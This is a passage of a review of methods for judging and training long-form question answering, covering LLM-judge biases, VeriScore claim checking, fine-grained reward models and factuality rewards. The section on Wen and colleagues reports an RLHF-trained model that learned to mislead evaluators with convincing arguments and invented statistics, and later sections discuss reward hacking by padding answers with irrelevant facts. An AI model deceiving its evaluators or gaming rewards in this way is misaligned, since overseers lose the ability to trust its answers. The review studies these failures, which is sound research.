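Detailed instructions helped on two datasets but made little difference on the third, WikiEval, where counting words shared with the reference text worked better than either judge. WikiEval's questions have closed answers, so a good answer resembles the reference. Word overlap was almost useless on ANTIQUE, which contains open questions that people asked each other on Yahoo! Answers.

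The paper's summary of findings reports no significant length bias in LLM judges, but its conclusion says they favour longer answers. The detailed results fit the conclusion better. Claude 3.5's scores rose with answer length on ASQA and WikiEval. GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.0's average scores stayed roughly the same there, but both models rarely gave long answers very low scores. On ANTIQUE, the judges' scores rose more with length than people's did. Even with detailed instructions, GPT-4o tended to favour answers with rarer words.

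Judges also preferred their own answers. Gemini's answers beat GPT-4o's 46.8% of the time when Gemini was the judge, but only about 26% of the time when GPT-4o or Claude was. The models ranked in the same order under every judge, so Xian and colleagues recommend relying on rankings more than scores and using several judges. But rankings won't help when systems are close, because a 20-point bias can easily reverse a small lead.

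#### Sentence by sentence

Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4o rate whole answers and single sentences using the same instructions as their physicians. When they compared ratings sentence by sentence, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians more about correctness and risks than it had on whole answers, but less about relevance. When they combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, agreement fell on all three qualities. The physicians had agreed more with one another about correctness under both scoring rules.

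They also report that the judge matched the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as the physicians matched each other. For correctness, that level of agreement is easy to reach because the physicians found so few errors. Under the combined rule, a judge that called every answer correct without reading it would agree with them about 97% of the time, for a Randolph's kappa of 0.93, compared with 0.88 among the physicians.

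### Checking claims automatically

Most current claim checkers follow FActScore in splitting an answer into claims and looking each one up. VeriScore, a widely used version from 2024, keeps only verifiable claims, uses the surrounding sentences to determine what each one refers to, and compares each claim with ten web search results.

Because precision alone rewards short answers, VeriScore combines it with a measure of how much an answer covers. If S is the number of supported claims, T the number of all claims and K a target number of supported claims, then

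precision = S / T

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Which mountain answer scores higher depends on K. Answer A has six supported claims out of eight, and Answer B has five out of five. With K set to 8, B leads by 0.77 to 0.75. At 10, both score 0.67, and at 20, A leads by 0.43 to 0.40. K is usually the typical number of claims in the answers under comparison, so adding another system to the study can change every system's score. Recall here also measures only the number of supported claims, so eight more true claims about mountains would raise A to 0.78 at a K of 20, whether or not they helped explain the cooking time.

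Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared VeriScore's verdicts with human labels. Two of the authors labelled 300 claims without seeing the verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two authors matched each other on 78%. VeriScore was much more reliable when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one. On the claims where both authors agreed, 97% of those it accepted were supported, but only 65% of those it rejected were unsupported.

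This has a large effect on scores when a model makes many errors. VeriScore gave an untrained model's biographies a precision of 35%. If its error rates in the audit held for all of these claims, the true figure would be about 57%. The evidence would support about a third of the claims it marked as unsupported, so a developer who used it to find sentences to fix would also waste effort.

The choice of evidence mattered even more. Checking the biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for models that wrote at length, and it changed the ranking. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Claim extraction, the first step, was also unstable. Two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers.

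Claim checkers can also ignore relevance. When a language model filtered out claims that didn't help answer the question, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. But the two people agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals, so the real drop is probably smaller.

Graders that use a list of required points are harder to assess because few studies measure their accuracy on single answers. The grader in Hwang and colleagues' benchmark matched experts on about 60% of pairs, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for telling which of two similar reports is more complete.

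### One reward model for each kind of error

In the usual form of training on preferences, developers first train a reward model on pairs of answers. It learns to give the preferred answer a higher score by minimizing

loss = −log(exp(w) / (exp(w) + exp(l)))

where w is the score of the winning answer and l the score of the losing one. The fraction is the Bradley–Terry formula used for leaderboards, applied to answers instead of systems. The developers then have a language model write answers and adjust it towards those with high scores. The whole answer gets one reward, at its end, so nothing in the reward shows which sentence earned or lost it.

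Wu and colleagues replaced this single reward with several, and placed most of them inside the answer. They did it in four steps:

1. They trained T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers so that it could do the task at all. The questions came from ASQA, and the model saw passages containing the information it needed.
2. They had it answer about 2,800 further questions. Workers marked the errors in one answer to each question and, as a separate task, compared four answers in pairs.
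3. They trained three reward models on the error marks. The first gives each clause +1 if it is relevant, coherent and not repetitive, and −1 otherwise. The second gives each sentence +1 if it predicts no factual error and −1 if it predicts one. The third gives the whole answer a score for completeness.
4. They trained T5 with all three rewards at once. For comparison, they trained a second copy on a single reward model built from the pairwise preferences.

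The two methods overlap in the third reward model. A missing point has no location in the answer, so the team used the marks for missing information to form pairs of answers, one more complete than the other, and trained the model on these comparisons.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The combined reward for each token is

reward = Σ (weight × score) − β × log(p / p₀)

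The sum covers every clause, sentence or answer that ends at that token. A sentence's factuality score is therefore added at its last token, and most tokens in the middle of a clause get no score. In the second part, p is the token's probability under the current model and p₀ is its probability before this training. This part penalizes the model for moving far from its original way of writing, and β sets the size of the penalty. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

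Because the scores are added up, a false sentence can still raise the total reward. The oven sentence in Answer A has two clauses. If the reward models mark both as relevant but detect the false claim, the sentence scores 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, leaving aside completeness and the drift penalty. A true version would score 1.1, so the reward strongly favors the truth, but it also slightly favors keeping the false sentence over deleting it. A true, single-clause sentence that is off topic also adds to the total, scoring 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

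#### How well it worked

The reward model for completeness picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the one for overall preference did so in 57.2%, where chance would give 50%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgements are more ambiguous. But the two models were tested on different pairs, and in the completeness pairs one answer may have been much more complete than the other. The relevance model classified 69.6% of clauses correctly, and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. However, a model that never predicted a factual error would be right about two thirds of the time, because only about a third of the sentences contained one.

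The trained systems scored as follows on the test questions:

| T5-large | Clauses without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Trained on preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Trained on error marks | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

These scores favour the last system because they come from the reward models used to train it. But workers who marked errors in 200 answers from each system found the same order. Preference training greatly reduced factual errors but increased irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. Error-based training reduced factual errors further.

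Workers also compared the two trained systems directly. They found the error-trained system's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other system's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. On 200 questions, that is 61 wins to 49, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that training on error marks reduced errors without making the answers less popular, even against a system trained on such preferences.

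Another experiment in the paper helps separate the effect of locating a fault from the effect of naming it. The team trained the model GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using the same toxicity detector to give a reward either once per text or after every sentence. Toxicity was the only kind of fault, so the two methods differed mainly in where the reward arrived. The average of the worst toxicity scores fell to 0.130 with one reward per text and to 0.081 with one per sentence. Locating faults therefore helped by itself, at least for toxicity, which a detector can recognize without looking anything up.

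#### Competing rewards

Separate rewards also let developers change their priorities without collecting new judgements. Wu and colleagues varied only the weight for relevance:

| Weight for relevance | Average length | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Longer answers were more factual because the model copied more from the passages it had been given, and copied text is usually accurate. When the relevance reward had a high weight, the model answered the question directly, and it made most of its factual errors in these direct answers. When the team removed the relevance reward, the answers became 75% longer and consisted largely of copied material.

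During training, badly chosen weights change the answers themselves. The reward models' errors are then harder to spot because the system has learned to score well on those models.

### Training people to approve wrong answers

Preference training made T5 more accurate, but the workers saw short answers alongside the relevant passages. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a case where errors were harder to see. Their model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The team trained the model in two separate runs, one using a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other using a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments.

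Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether the model's choice was right. They had the passage and earned more for correct decisions. They approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after it was trained on the Arena-based reward, and 6.0 points more often after it was trained on the other reward, though its answers were barely more accurate.

| Reward used in training | Evaluators' mistakes, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
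|---|---|---|
| Based on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Based on judgements of arguments | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Passing simple tests (programs) | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The programs in the bottom row came from a separate model, whose reward imitated evaluators' habit of running a few simple tests. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, the evaluators ended up choosing wrongly between two options 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

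No one had instructed the model to mislead. Before training, it often argued for a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence or switched partway from defending one option to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. When the team instead rewarded the model for being correct, its answers improved and its wrong ones misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause.

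This experiment gives only indirect evidence about pairwise preference for long answers, because the evaluators judged whether one answer was correct, under a time limit that left most of the passage unread. Even before training, they were wrong about 40% of the time. Giving annotators more time may not be enough, though, because the reward model based on arguments had learned from people with no time limit and still led to misleading answers.

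Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether fine-grained feedback of the kind Wu's team collected would be more reliable. Supporters of error annotation would expect it to be, since annotators who must check each statement should be harder to persuade. But Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, who were also marking errors, missed more of them in confident answers. If annotators don't mark a persuasive false claim, a reward model trained on their marks will reward it too.

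### Rewards for true claims

Newer systems avoid this by checking claims against documents during training, but rewarding the share of correct claims tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) explains. That paper also rejects LLM judges as a factuality reward because the judges make factual mistakes of their own. The reward it proposes, as Amatya and colleagues write it out, is

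reward = S / (1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × J

S and T are again the numbers of supported claims and all claims, J is a language model's rating of the answer's relevance, and a and b are weights. The first term slightly favours detail, because an answer made up of one true claim scores 0.5 and an answer made up of nine scores 0.9. On this term, Answer A scores 0.67 and Answer B scores 0.83. Padding A with eight more true claims raises its first term to 0.82, and if a is 0.1, the second term puts the padded answer ahead of B.

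Other designs have the same problem and address it differently. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an answer 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" would earn the full point, so the method also subtracts a penalty based on information density. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a length penalty and an ordinary preference reward model. The preference model is meant to keep the answers readable, which the checklist doesn't cover.

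The method most similar to Wu's sentence rewards is in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025). It rewards each sentence of a model's reasoning that the evidence supports and separately rewards a correct final answer. Checking claims during training had become established enough that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used two such rewards, one graded and one all-or-nothing, as standard baselines.

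#### An independent test

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods for training models to be more factual. They tested the methods in their original setups, then applied all five to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results on about 490 biographies and counts only claims that were both supported and relevant.

| Training method | Supported, relevant claims per biography | Precision | F1@20 |
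|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 10.6 | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 9.7 | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 10.4 | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 10.0 | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 9.0 | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because its answers contain almost no information. The team had trained it on short questions with short answers, and it replied to requests for a biography with a sentence or a single word. FactGRPO, the team's name for the method with the formula above, made the only other significant gain over the original model, and that gain was tiny. FactAlign, which is the most similar of the five to Wu's method because it uses labels for single sentences as well as whole answers, had almost no effect.

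A similarly misleading gain appeared on short factual questions. Training with FLAME raised the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%, but only because the model declined more questions. It still answered about 3% of all questions correctly.

Rewards for true claims could still work despite these results. The team trained each method only once and with less compute than the original developers used, running FactGRPO for a tenth of its published training steps. FactAlign's original released model improved on its starting point by 2.7 points, though the team's own version got worse. VeriScore also rejects many supported claims, so it could miss a small real improvement.

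The evidence that models exploited the rewards by adding irrelevant facts is also mixed. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of such facts, so a model could increase its reward by adding them. But they appeared in 36% of its biographies, the bottom of the 36% to 46% range across all the methods that wrote at length. These figures don't show that training taught the model to exploit the reward.

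The test of FLAME in its original setup is the most useful for comparing the two kinds of judgement. For factual questions, FLAME builds its training pairs by ranking answers on their share of supported claims. The team confirmed, using a model with 70 billion parameters, that this made biographies more factual. FLAME's developers had also reported no loss in general quality, with an LLM judge preferring its answers to those of an ordinarily trained model 51.2% of the time. In the new test, the figure was 37.7%. The team had to replace parts of the original setup, including the judge, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a drop is what one would expect if rewarding true claims leaves out much of what makes people, or LLM judges, prefer an answer.

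### Repairing answers with error marks

Developers can also use error marks to revise a model's answers. Sachdeva and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 on the experts' marks in HaluQuestQA. Their feedback model labels each sentence of an answer as complete or incomplete and explains what is missing. A second model then rewrites the answer using these comments.

The feedback model didn't locate gaps very well. In 37% of cases it picked the sentence the expert marked, in 24% a neighbouring sentence, and in 39% an unrelated one. Without the special training, the same model found the exact sentence 24% of the time. The feedback model also invented web references in about 20% of test cases. Generating 20 comments for each answer and keeping the one most consistent with the rest halved this rate.

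The rewritten answers nevertheless looked much better. An automatic error detector, TIGERScore, found errors in these shares of the answers:

| | HaluQuestQA | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 19.6% | 34.8% | 22.9% |
| Rewritten with a request to improve | 1.3% | 20.9% | 10.1% |
| Rewritten with a request to be more complete and accurate | 1.3% | 18.7% | 6.1% |
| Rewritten with sentence-level feedback | 0.7% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
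| Rewritten with the experts' own feedback | 2.6% | not tested | not tested |

Simply asking the model to rewrite its answers produced most of the improvement. Sentence-level feedback added a little on ASQA and ELI5. The HaluQuestQA test set had only 51 answers, each rewritten three times, so 0.7% and 1.3% are one and two faulty answers out of 153. With so few answers, the apparent advantage over the experts' feedback, which left four faulty answers, is too small to mean much.

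In the paper's headline result, people preferred the rewritten answers about 84% of the time. That figure is the average of 92% on HaluQuestQA, 60% on ASQA and 100% on ELI5, with about 50 questions from each. The annotators were told to consider accuracy and relevance, but the figure measures which answer they chose, not how many errors the rewriting removed. They also compared the rewrites only with the original answers. A test of whether the error marks themselves improved the answers would need to compare these rewrites with ones produced by simply asking for a more complete and accurate answer.
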